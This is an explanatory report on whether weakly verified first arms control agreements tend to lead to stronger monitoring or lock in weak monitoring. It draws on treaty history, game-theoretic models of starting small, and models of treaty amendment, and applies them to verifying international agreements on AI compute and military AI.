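# Whether Weakly Verified First Agreements Lead to Stronger Monitoring, and What Decides It for AI

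## What a weakly verified agreement is and how it can develop

International agreements to limit dangerous technologies usually combine a promise, such as to scrap a class of missile or stop making a chemical, with some way for each party to find out whether the others keep it. The checks often lag behind the promise. A government that wants an agreement but lacks the tools or access to check it properly can sign now with poor checks or wait for good ones. People who favour signing expect the agreement to lead to better checks, while those who favour waiting fear that the poor checks will last and that a rival will cheat undetected in the meantime. Diplomats and scholars have had this argument over nuclear weapons for decades. It has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to make promises to each other before anyone has built the tools to check them.

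Official guidance favors effective verification but allows states to proceed without it. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) recommended that, where circumstances allow, states define their commitments in a way that permits effective verification. The panel added that states that cannot verify with confidence may wish to go ahead by "other appropriate means". American practice is similar. A president who submits a treaty to the Senate must attach a formal assessment of how well the United States can verify it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised administrations to admit when they cannot effectively verify an agreement, since the country can still pursue it if doing so serves its interest.

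How much a government gains by waiting depends on what the agreement covers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states could verify in 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could not verify rules on the computations run in data centres in 2025, but they could after the five years. Their ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". A government that waits for good checks on data centres might therefore get them around 2030, but it could wait indefinitely for good checks on autonomous weapons.

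### Verification and monitoring

Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party keeps its commitments, and monitoring is the part that gathers the evidence. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), written for the research service of the US Congress, divides verification into five components. The first is the treaty language, which defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems then collect data, and analysts use the data to work out what the other country is doing. Political leaders judge whether this violates the treaty, and if it does, they look for a resolution, which can range from a quiet question to leaving the treaty. Woolf calls verification "almost always a matter of judgment" because the data and the treaty text are both often ambiguous.

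A dispute from the 1980s shows that monitoring can detect a possible violation without resolving it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. The dispute ended only when Moscow admitted the violation and returned to compliance (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

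No agreement is perfectly verifiable, so calling one "weakly verified" requires a threshold. In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lenient, because a violation with no military value could still do political harm, and asked for "effective" verification that would detect lesser violations too. Woolf observes that the two standards came out much alike in testimony to the Senate. Based on what they share, this report calls an agreement weakly verified if a significant violation has a fair chance of going undetected because monitoring tools or access are lacking. Detection must also be timely, because evidence is of little use once the violator has secured its advantage. The weak phase is the period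 between such an agreement and the stronger verification that its supporters expect to follow.

### The scale of monitoring

A promise with no verification is at the bottom of the scale. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. The treaty had no verification provisions and no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each side declared a number that the other had no means of confirming. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that this did not matter, because the treaty only codified reductions that both sides had already announced.

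Under self-reporting, the parties describe their own conduct and nobody checks what they say. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, submit reports on their activities, and United Nations staff collect and circulate them. No inspectors check the reports against what happens in the laboratories.

National technical means are the tools a state uses to monitor another without access to its territory, such as satellites and seismometers. The 1972 agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on them. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's systems or conceal forces in ways that would impede them, but did not specify what would count as impeding. SALT II, signed in 1979, added a simple exchange of data on weapon numbers. It also banned coding missile-test signals where this would impede verification,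 but let the testing country decide which signals the other side needed.

On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility, gives the closest view. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to allow extensive on-site inspections on American and Soviet soil. Inspectors visited the places that had housed the banned missiles and kept a continuous watch outside one assembly plant in each country. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) went further and included visits to suspect sites and inspections to confirm the baseline, which is the declared starting inventory against which later inspectors compare what they find. A challenge inspection is one that a party demands because it suspects a violation. The United Nations panel noted that parties to some agreements use challenge inspections routinely, while parties to others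 hardly ever do.

Many arms control agreements have little or no oversight. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none.

Whether an agreement is weakly verified depends on its rules as well as its place on the scale, because the same tool can be good enough for one rule and useless for another. In the early 1960s, national technical means made the Limited Test Ban Treaty possible because they could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but they could not settle doubts about explosions underground. The treaty left underground explosions out, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they would need. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, by contrast, allowed on-site inspection from the start, but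 on a continent where the parties were to have no military installations anyway.

### Demands and checks

How much an agreement demands is separate from how well compliance is checked, though people who call an agreement "stronger" often don't distinguish the two. The Moscow Treaty demanded fewer warheads than START but had no checks of its own. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the numbers again and included inspections, which were simpler and cheaper than those in the 1991 START treaty. Checks can also become stricter without any change in what an agreement demands. An additional protocol gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, wider access to sites, but the states that accepted it took on no new limit on what they could do with nuclear material.

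The stricter an agreement's limits, the better its monitoring may need to be. Podvig and Woolf point out that several US-Soviet treaties ratified choices about forces that the parties would probably have made anyway. Violating such limits would have gained little, so the other side could tolerate some ambiguity. Violations matter more after deep cuts. A hundred hidden warheads add 5 per cent to an arsenal of 2,000 and 50 per cent to an arsenal of 200, so monitoring that misses a hundred warheads may be acceptable under the first limit and dangerous under the second. Governments can thus turn a tolerably verified agreement into a weakly verified one by adopting stricter limits without improving the monitoring.

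### Four outcomes

Monitoring may strengthen after a weak start as the parties gain tools or access they lacked, either by amending the first agreement or by signing another. US-Soviet monitoring moved from satellites to inspectors through a series of separate treaties, so the change does not appear in the text of SALT I. Monitoring may also stay the same. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, and an attempt to add a verification protocol failed in 2001.

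Decay means that monitoring shrinks while the commitment formally stands. Before New START expired, Russia announced it was suspending its participation, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, and accused the United States of non-compliance. Collapse means that the agreement ends with nothing in its place. The INF Treaty ended this way in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Both treaties began with strong verification, so they show that parties can lose good monitoring, but they aren't specifically evidence about agreements that start with weak verification.

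Whether an agreement "stayed as it was" is harder to judge when the technology is advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day and the large-scale training that produces them. One country leads and another is six months behind. Both stop advancing, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that secretly restarted would move faster the longer the pause had lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it restarted at the outset, but only 5.74 months if it restarted two years into the pause. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret restart. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties after month 18.9, or after month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.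 These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real country's position, but the mechanism applies more generally because the same inspections provide less protection each year wherever computing power keeps growing.

### What would show a ratchet or lock-in

In a ratchet, each step of monitoring makes the next step easier and reversal harder. In lock-in, the first agreement makes stronger monitoring harder to reach than it would otherwise have been. Both terms describe what the first agreement caused, which cannot be determined from its later history alone.

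The dispute over weak first agreements is about the difference between the monitoring that exists some years after signing and the monitoring that would have existed on the same date if nobody had signed. A historian can observe the first and compare it with the level at signature, but that comparison doesn't show whether the agreement helped. For example, monitoring might rise from 2 to 4 on some scale. If it would have stood at 1 without the agreement, the agreement helped. If governments would instead have held out for inspectors and reached 7, the agreement held monitoring back. A flat record is just as ambiguous. Monitoring that stays at 2 is a gain if it would otherwise have been 0, although a gain with no further step after it is not a ratchet.

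The US-Soviet record looks like a ratchet, but monitoring might have grown stronger even without the early agreements. According to Podvig and Woolf, most experts agree that relations between the two countries changed before their approach to the negotiations did, which makes the INF Treaty and START results of the thaw more than causes of it. On that reading, inspectors might have arrived in 1987 with or without SALT I. Both countries would also have flown their satellites for ordinary intelligence purposes without the treaty. Better candidates for SALT I's influence are things that exist only because of a treaty, such as the standing commission it created, where the two sides could raise suspected violations. Every later treaty that Podvig and Woolf examine had a commission of its own. The ratchet claim depends on questions such as whether the later negotiators would have invented one anyway.

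The claim that a weak agreement locks in weak monitoring carries the same burden of proof. Someone who blames the Biological Weapons Convention for the lack of inspectors has to argue that states would have accepted inspectors if they had not already had a convention without them. Another possible explanation is that biological weapons work is hard to verify, because it can use civilian equipment and is hard to tell apart from legitimate research. The criticism also depends on the alternative the critic has in mind. A weak start looks much worse compared with a well-verified treaty a few years later than compared with no treaty at all.

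### What an AI agreement would have to check

Verifying an AI agreement might require finding out where the specialised chips are, which data centres hold them, what training runs take place there, and how companies and armies use the finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into checking that large computing clusters are used as their owners declare and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that one search for data centres, aimed only at large sites, located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 high-end chips. Inspectors could visit known data centres today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026),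 but nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the devices meant to reveal this until research on them advances substantially. Governments have started making commitments despite these gaps. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the November understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now it is only a promise, and it concerns military AI,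 the area where Harack and colleagues expect five years of work on verification to achieve the least.

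## The argument that a weak start builds the means for stronger monitoring

Supporters of early signing accept that weak monitoring has limits, but argue that governments seldom pay for what strong monitoring needs until they have an agreement. It needs trained staff, tested methods, records of what each party had at the start, and experience of how the partner behaves. On this view, a government that refuses to sign until good monitoring is available may be waiting for something that only signing would produce.

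In *On Compliance*, an article about why states keep treaties, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) make this argument about treaties in general. They observe that many treaties start with "a low obligational ante" and raise it as the parties gain experience. They argue that a vague first deal, which activists tend to dismiss as a lowest common denominator, may be the point at which governments begin to take the problem seriously.

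The ozone treaties are one of their main examples. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its parties only to cooperate on research, share information and bring their policies closer together, each according to its means. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to cut their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, to half of 1986 levels by 2000. By June 1990 the parties had agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

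The change in those five years was in what the parties had to do, so European air pollution is a better example for an argument about monitoring. States signed a general convention in 1979. In 1984 they agreed on long-term funding for a shared programme to measure pollutants that cross borders, before agreeing on a first limit on sulphur emissions in 1985. But the convention can't explain all of the monitoring, because the programme was already running when states signed the convention.

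### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call an agreement hard law when it sets precise, legally binding obligations and gives a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, authority to interpret and apply them. Soft law relaxes at least one of those features. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves more room for compromise. It also helps states deal with uncertainty. A government that doesn't know what foreign inspectors would learn at its facilities can accept a loose commitment, see how it works and decide about inspectors later.

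But a government may choose soft law because it is soft and have no wish to go further. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that states use soft law to limit what they lose when a violation leads to sanctions. A government that reasons this way in 2026 will probably still do so in 2030. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, say that hard and soft law can be antagonists, as well as alternatives and complements. A state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer one to weaken it.

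Hard law also does not guarantee strong monitoring, since the Moscow Treaty was binding but unverified. Evidence that soft agreements harden over time therefore supports the case for a weak start only if the hardening gives someone the authority to gather evidence.

### A standing body with staff and methods

Many agreements create a committee or a secretariat. Over the years, its staff can build up routines and technical skill that no ministry would have assembled before there was a treaty. These bodies also give governments that want stricter compliance a place to press for it. Chayes and Chayes mention that the Netherlands, which often took the lead on European environmental agreements, tried to raise the standard for everyone.

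A standing body can sometimes change the rules without a new treaty. Formal amendments are slow, and any dissatisfied party can refuse to ratify them. Some treaties therefore let a governing board interpret the text, and others put technical matters in an annex that the parties can alter by vote. The members of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt operating and safety rules that bind all of them, though a member can often opt out. If negotiators put monitoring procedures in such an annex, the parties can tighten them later without going back to every legislature.

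The history of oil pollution at sea shows how long the process can take. The first treaty to address it, in 1954, and its successors limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water on a voyage. Hardly anyone could check this on the open ocean. When compliance was poor, the United Nations' maritime organisation tightened the limits, which achieved little. In 1978 it gave up on measuring discharges and required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the water never mixes with oil. Shipping authorities can easily see whether a ship has these tanks. Compliance came close to 100 per cent, and the new ships discharged almost no oil.

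A supporter of weak starts can fairly cite this case, since the parties spent 24 years under a rule they could not monitor and then found one they could. But Chayes and Chayes attribute the change largely to domestic politics. Environmental groups gained ground on shipping interests in the member states, and the major oil companies, which had sided with the shippers, changed their position under pressure. The winners could then act through the organisation. It is harder to say whether they needed 24 years of weak rules to get one that could be monitored.

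A standing body may also have no role in gathering evidence. Dai, a political scientist who studies how treaties generate information about compliance, contrasts the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors make routine and special visits, with most human rights treaties, whose bodies do not work this way. The growth of the IAEA's safeguards is therefore weaker evidence that a weak start leads to stronger monitoring, because that agency started with a right to inspect. A secretariat that only collects and circulates reports would have to change much more to reach the same point.

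### Experts who want better monitoring

People who spend years on an agreement tend to want it to work. Chayes and Chayes cite the legal scholar Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, when meetings were like a reunion of its drafters. Many of them would have found a violation personally embarrassing. Officials like these have an interest in better monitoring, since an undetected violation undermines their work.

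Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that experts helped to create nuclear arms control. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share an understanding of how a problem works and what might be done about it. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on specialists' theories and models to predict what one would be like. In Adler's account, an American epistemic community played a key part in spreading the idea and practice of arms control to other countries. The ratchet argument has a further step, in which an agreement gives experts on both sides budgets, a common vocabulary and counterparts to talk to, and they then press their own governments for better monitoring.

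Adler's history doesn't quite support that addition. The experts he describes helped bring arms control about, so they were at work before any agreement could have created their community. A community that forms without a treaty might also push for inspectors without one. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War are a better test of the claim, because they worked together on methods for detecting nuclear tests before a comprehensive ban existed.

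Experts also need politicians who will listen. Adler's community was several factions that joined forces against common rivals, and its ideas spread only after political leaders chose them. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), an international institution is likely to help domestic supporters of compliance only if they are strong enough to beat those who gain from the status quo, but not so strong that they would have won anyway. The post does not say how often this happens.

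A government that has demanded inspections for years may change its mind when it can have them. When the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection with almost no limits in 1987, the United States drew back from its earlier insistence on it, as Chayes and Chayes note, and did the same in the talks on chemical weapons. Unlimited inspection would have opened American sites too, and the United States was reluctant to go ahead even though it had the technical means and could have had the access. More experts and a better-staffed secretariat would not necessarily have overcome that reluctance.

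### Reporting and having to explain

Once every party files a yearly report, a party that stops draws attention. Inside a government, reporting also becomes someone's job, following the treaty becomes routine, and an official who wants to break the treaty has to persuade reluctant colleagues.

Chayes and Chayes describe a similar pressure between governments. When a state's conduct looks suspicious, other states ask it to explain and can examine each explanation it gives. As the innocent explanations run out, the state has to choose between complying and openly defying the treaty, an uncomfortable choice even for a great power. They cite the Krasnoyarsk radar as an example.

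Disputes of this kind can also improve the rules. SALT I banned concealment only in vague terms, and in its early years the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them. SALT II settled the dispute by specifically banning silo shelters that impede verification. This is about as clear a case as the record offers of a dispute over a weak first rule leading to a better one. The improvement was modest, though, and the United States never ratified SALT II.

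The record of reporting is poor. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the parties had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the staff or expertise to collect the figures. This weakens the argument that a refusal to report stands out, because a cheat that files nothing is hard to tell apart from the many members that are late for innocent reasons.

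The parties to the Montreal Protocol did respond, setting up a group of experts on reporting and offering technical help, with some success. Chayes and Chayes argue that they made this effort because the protocol could not function without accurate figures. In many other treaties, reports are peripheral to the bargain, and governments treat a missing one as a technicality. So reporting seems to improve when a treaty depends on it, and an agreement with vague commitments gives the parties little reason to chase a missing report.

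Asking for explanations works only if somebody first notices something to ask about. American satellites could detect a giant radar in Siberia, but under a weakly verified agreement, the parties may not notice anything that would let them apply the pressure Chayes and Chayes describe.

### Early declarations as a baseline

A baseline is easiest to record at the start, before records disappear and people retire. A target of half of 1986 consumption means little for a country that has no figure for 1986.

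Even a declaration that nobody can check at the time may be worth having if the stock is small and growing. The state has less to hide then, and must keep every later declaration consistent with the first. A false figure has to match purchase orders, production records and staff memories for as long as the agreement lasts, so an inspector who arrives ten years later needs to find only one mismatch.

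But a false baseline can do damage that having no baseline would not. Suppose a state has 1,100 warheads but declares 1,000, and nobody checks. A decade later, inspectors visit the declared sites, count 1,000 warheads and confirm the declaration. The other side is now more confident in a figure that was wrong from the beginning, and it may agree to deep cuts because of it. The risk depends heavily on whether anyone can test the first declaration independently, for example against satellite images or trade records. The same problem would arise with declarations of AI chips.

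### Finding out whether the partner is a cheat

The economic theory of "starting small" describes how parties who distrust each other can learn by dealing with each other. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) introduces it with the example of a manager who does not know whether a new employee will shirk. In each period of the paper's model, one player decides how much to entrust to the other, who then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both players, while betrayal benefits the betrayer, hurts the other player and ends the relationship. These gains and losses are proportional to the amount entrusted. Only the second player knows how tempting betrayal is.

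The stakes in the model's equilibrium start low and rise gradually to their maximum. Bad partners betray and drop out along the way, while good partners continue to the maximum. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) covers the case in which two partners are unsure of each other. There, too, good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they are at the start, which is encouraging for two rival governments.

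A simple example shows what it depends on. A government faces a partner that is a cheat with probability 0.4 and honest with probability 0.6. Cooperating with an honest partner earns the government the amount of the stake, and being cheated costs it three times the stake. Staying out earns nothing. If the government agrees at once to a stake of 10, its expected result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6,

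so it would do better to stay out. Now suppose it begins with a stake of 1 and moves to 10 only if all goes well. A cheat cheats in the first round, the government catches it, and there is no second round. The expected result becomes

0.6 × (1 + 10) − 0.4 × 3 = 5.4.

For a small loss in the first round, the government has avoided a large one in the second.

This assumes that the government catches every cheat, which is what weak verification cannot promise. Let *d* be the probability that it catches first-round cheating, and suppose that a cheat it misses cheats again in the second round. The expected result is then

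0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × [3 + 30 × (1 − *d*)] = 12*d* − 6.6.

The government can expect to gain only if *d* is above 0.55. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, its expected loss is 3. If the chance is zero, its expected loss is 6.6, which is worse than if it had risked the full stake at once, because it has added the trial's losses and learned nothing. False alarms raise the threshold to 0.65 if the government wrongly accuses an honest partner one time in five and then calls off the second round.

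A more patient cheat causes a different problem. It behaves perfectly in the first round, earns the government's trust and cheats when the stake is 10. The expected result is

0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × (1 − 30) = −5.

Better monitoring in the first round makes no difference here, because there was no violation to detect. Waiting is also the sensible policy for this cheat. If cheating brings it twice the stake, it gets 2 by cheating in the first round and being caught, and 21 by waiting (1 from honest cooperation in the first round and 20 from cheating in the second). It would cheat in the first round only if it thought the second had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

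A small start therefore helps only if the government learns something about its partner in the first phase, which requires cheats to break the agreement early and the government to notice. With perfect detection, the government breaks even when about 48 per cent of cheats break the agreement in the first round. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the required share rises to 62.5 per cent.

The example also shows why Chayes and Chayes can worry less about cheating than most arms control officials do. They hold that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that most lapses come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or the time that change takes. With these payoffs, if fewer than one partner in four is a cheat, the government can agree to the full stake at once and still expect to gain. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that their starting point is an assumption that nobody can prove.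 Critics add that states comply easily with undemanding treaties, so a good record under those treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

### How small the start can be

Theorists deal with the patient cheat by controlling how fast the stakes rise. Hua and Watson explain that a bad partner betrays now only if it does not expect much higher stakes soon. If the stakes rise slowly, an impatient cheat will not wait. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson's *Starting Small*, a study of a prisoner's dilemma played twice, likewise recommends a second stage with larger stakes, "but not too much larger". A jump from 1 to 10 would give a cheat a reason to wait.

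In 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to states. In his two-round model, benign states prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, and hostile states prefer exploitation. If the first-round stakes are too low, hostile states cooperate too, so that they can exploit their partner later. If the stakes are too high, benign states don't dare to cooperate. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate, so a state that cooperates proves its good intentions. Kydd concluded that this middle range of stakes exists however little the states trust each other at first.

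Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and the experiment's payoffs can be used to calculate where the range begins. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents, multiplied by the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second, but gains 67 cents in the second round if the partner is benign. A hostile player therefore earns more by waiting unless the first-round stakes, as a fraction of the second-round stakes, are at least twice the probability that a partner is benign. If a third of players are benign, the first-round stakes must be at least two thirds of the later ones, and if half are benign, they must be at least as large. Greater trust makes hostile players harder to expose, because those who wait are more likely to have a benign partner to exploit in the second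 round.

This is a problem for cautious first agreements. States like to begin with commitments that demand almost nothing of them, and a hostile state can keep such a commitment as easily as a benign one. With these payoffs, a first round worth a tenth of the second would expose cheats only if at most one player in twenty were benign.

The experiment supported the direction of Kydd's argument. When first-round stakes were a fifth of the later ones, benign players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated. When first-round stakes were twice the later ones, they made up nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when first-round stakes were in the middle of the range. But the effects were much smaller than the model predicts, and initial distrust mattered a good deal. Where only a third of players were benign, pairs of benign players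 failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at mid-range stakes. Other experiments that Hua and Watson review are more favourable. In one, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, people who seriously doubted their partners still built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes gradually.

In all of this work, each side can see what the other has done. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, each player learned the other's choice before the second round began, and in Hua and Watson's model, betrayal is always visible. The theory therefore supports starting with low stakes when each side can clearly observe its partner's conduct. A weakly verified agreement may have low stakes, but by definition it makes that conduct hard to observe, so the models don't directly support it.

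*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) is closer to this case, though it is about firms. A buyer in a rich country places a trial order with an unfamiliar supplier in a poorer one, mainly to find out whether the supplier can handle a large project. The trial reveals this only with some probability, which the buyer can raise by spending more, for example on sending engineers to the factory. If the trial reveals nothing, the buyer knows no more than before and runs it again. For states, the equivalent would be a weak phase that continues because it never produces the evidence needed to end it.

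Rauch and Watson also point out that a buyer learns more from a trial order the more closely it resembles the product the buyer eventually wants. By that logic, a first agreement meant to lead to inspections of military sites should include a few visits to such sites, even unimportant ones. Exchanging statements would reveal less about how each side would handle inspections.

A government also judges its partner's conduct by what the partner's leaders have put at risk. *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War, argues that American policymakers believe such gestures when they can see that the leaders making them risk political damage at home if the gesture fails. Leaders take that risk when they let foreign inspectors into a weapons plant over the objections of their own generals, but not when they sign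 a vague and popular declaration. They could open a single plant in this way long before anyone can verify the whole agreement.

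## The argument that a weak start makes weak monitoring permanent

Critics of weak first agreements accept that a treaty creates habits, offices and expectations, but they think these will protect whatever terms the parties started with. In their view, signing a treaty with poor monitoring makes good monitoring harder to get later, because reluctant states can point to the existing treaty and the public pressure that might have moved them has eased.

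### Changes that reluctant members can block

The formal version of the argument concerns how members change a treaty once it is in force. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models a treaty that sets one level of cooperation for everyone, such as a cut in pollution or the number of inspections each member must accept in a year. Each state has an ideal point, the level it likes best, and prefers levels closer to that point. Members vote on any change.

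Suppose 31 states are numbered from the most reluctant about monitoring to the keenest, and changing the treaty takes two thirds of the votes, or 21. If the treaty sets monitoring at the level state 11 prefers, the 20 keener states want more monitoring but are one vote short. If it sets monitoring at the level state 21 prefers, the 20 more reluctant states want less but are also one vote short. A treaty that starts at either level, or anywhere between them, therefore stays where it started.

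Now suppose that every state gradually comes to want more. To put illustrative numbers on it, let state 1 want one inspection a year, state 2 want two, and so on up to 31, and let each state want one more every year. A treaty that starts at 16 inspections, the middle state's ideal, does not change for five years, by which time the middle state wants 21. Only when state 11 also wants more than 16 are there enough votes. From then on, if members vote often, the treaty rises at state 11's pace and stays five inspections behind the middle state. Other voting rules change both the wait and the state that ends it:

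| Rule for changes | Votes needed | Stable range (ideal points) | Years a treaty starting at 16 stays there | State that then sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 | State 16 only | 0 | State 16 |
| Two thirds | 21 | States 11 to 21 | 5 | State 11 |
| Unanimity | 31 | States 1 to 31 | 15 | State 1 |

Arms control is usually closest to the unanimity row, since an amendment does not normally bind a state that rejects it.

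In this model, weak terms do less lasting harm than reluctant members. Suppose two treaties use the two-thirds rule, one starting at 11 inspections and the other at 21. The first rises every year, while the second stays at 21 until the number state 11 prefers catches up in year ten. After that the two are identical, so the weak start leads to ten years of weaker monitoring but no permanent loss. Membership has a lasting effect. If only the 11 keenest states join, a change needs eight votes and state 24 has the deciding one, so their treaty ends up 13 inspections above the one that includes everybody.

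This argument favors starting with a few willing members and admitting others as they come to want stronger terms. That is different from holding out for strong terms at the start, since a small group of enthusiasts could sign a weakly verified agreement as easily as a large group could. The approach is of little use to the United States and China, because neither can leave out the country it most wants to check. With only two parties, each can veto stronger terms whether or not they have already signed an agreement. A critic of a weak US-Chinese agreement therefore needs another reason to think that signing it would make stronger monitoring harder to reach.

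The model can be tested against the record. If it is right, monitoring should stay flat for years after most members have come to want more, then rise in small steps. Treaties that are easier to amend should improve sooner, and those that began with a few willing members should end up stricter. Downs and colleagues also tested this last prediction statistically.

### Whether reluctant members dilute a treaty

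Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disputes the premise that reluctant members weaken the terms for everyone. He traces the supposed trade-off between breadth (many members) and depth (demanding terms) to the assumption that all members must set their policies at the same level. Many treaties do not require this. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, left its members with different levels of ozone-depleting substances.

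In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a separate pollution limit for each state it invites, and the treaty takes effect only if all of them accept. In his five-state example, four keen states would emit one unit each without a treaty, and a reluctant fifth would emit two. If all five sign, the proposer emits 0.51 units, the other three keen states 0.11 each and the reluctant state 1.34, for a total of 2.18. If the keen states leave the reluctant one out, it still emits two units, while the proposer emits 0.47 and its three partners 0.33 each, for a total of 3.47. The three partners cut more deeply when the reluctant state joins because its reduction makes the treaty worth more to them, so the proposer can ask for more in return.

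The result depends on the generous assumption that if the fifth state refuses to join, no one gets a treaty until the next round of talks. Otherwise, that state would be better off staying out and enjoying the others' cuts. Gilligan admits that real treaties seldom need every relevant state to ratify. He also doubts that voting is a good model of treaties, since a state that loses a vote can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

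Gilligan's objection depends on whether members can accept different amounts of monitoring. Under the IAEA they can, because the additional protocol is optional. Rivals, however, usually insist on equal access, as in the INF Treaty. The objection is therefore more persuasive for an agreement among many countries than for one between the United States and China, where the more reluctant side is likely to set the level of monitoring for both.

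Later studies suggest that the trade-off is even less general. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions. A treaty can therefore combine undemanding limits with strict monitoring, as the Antarctic Treaty did. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in first agreements among groups of states, whose preferences differ widely at that stage, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If arms control works the same way, a broad first agreement will probably be shallow but need not remain so. In the climate cooperation model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad and shallow agreements are also short-lived, and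 an agreement that soon ends can't keep monitoring weak for long.

### Early rules for new technologies

States may also write weak rules early because they know too little to write better ones. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that when a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control is slow and expensive.

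*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) applies a similar idea to treaties. When a technology is new, a few countries own most of it and want to stay free to use it, while others want limits on it or a share of its benefits. Nobody is sure what it will do or earn. States therefore settle for declarations and guidelines. As the technology spreads and people understand it better, governments could agree on more, but by then industries, ministries and professional routines have developed around it. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. The early guidelines are part of it, because negotiators build on them instead of starting again. Later rules become legally binding, but their content differs little from the early guidelines.

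Nuclear power is Rabitz's example of a mature technology. Four countries deployed the first pressurised water reactors in the 1950s, and 32 countries had reactors by 2024. Between 1978 and 1994, international rules on nuclear safety became more binding without giving inspectors much more to do. The IAEA issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance afterwards. Both gave legal force to existing practices, and neither dealt with preventing accidents. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety gave legal force to existing technical guidance, but its rules on reporting and review are weak. Rabitz cites scholars who regard monitoring and verification as a sticking point for nuclear safety as a whole.

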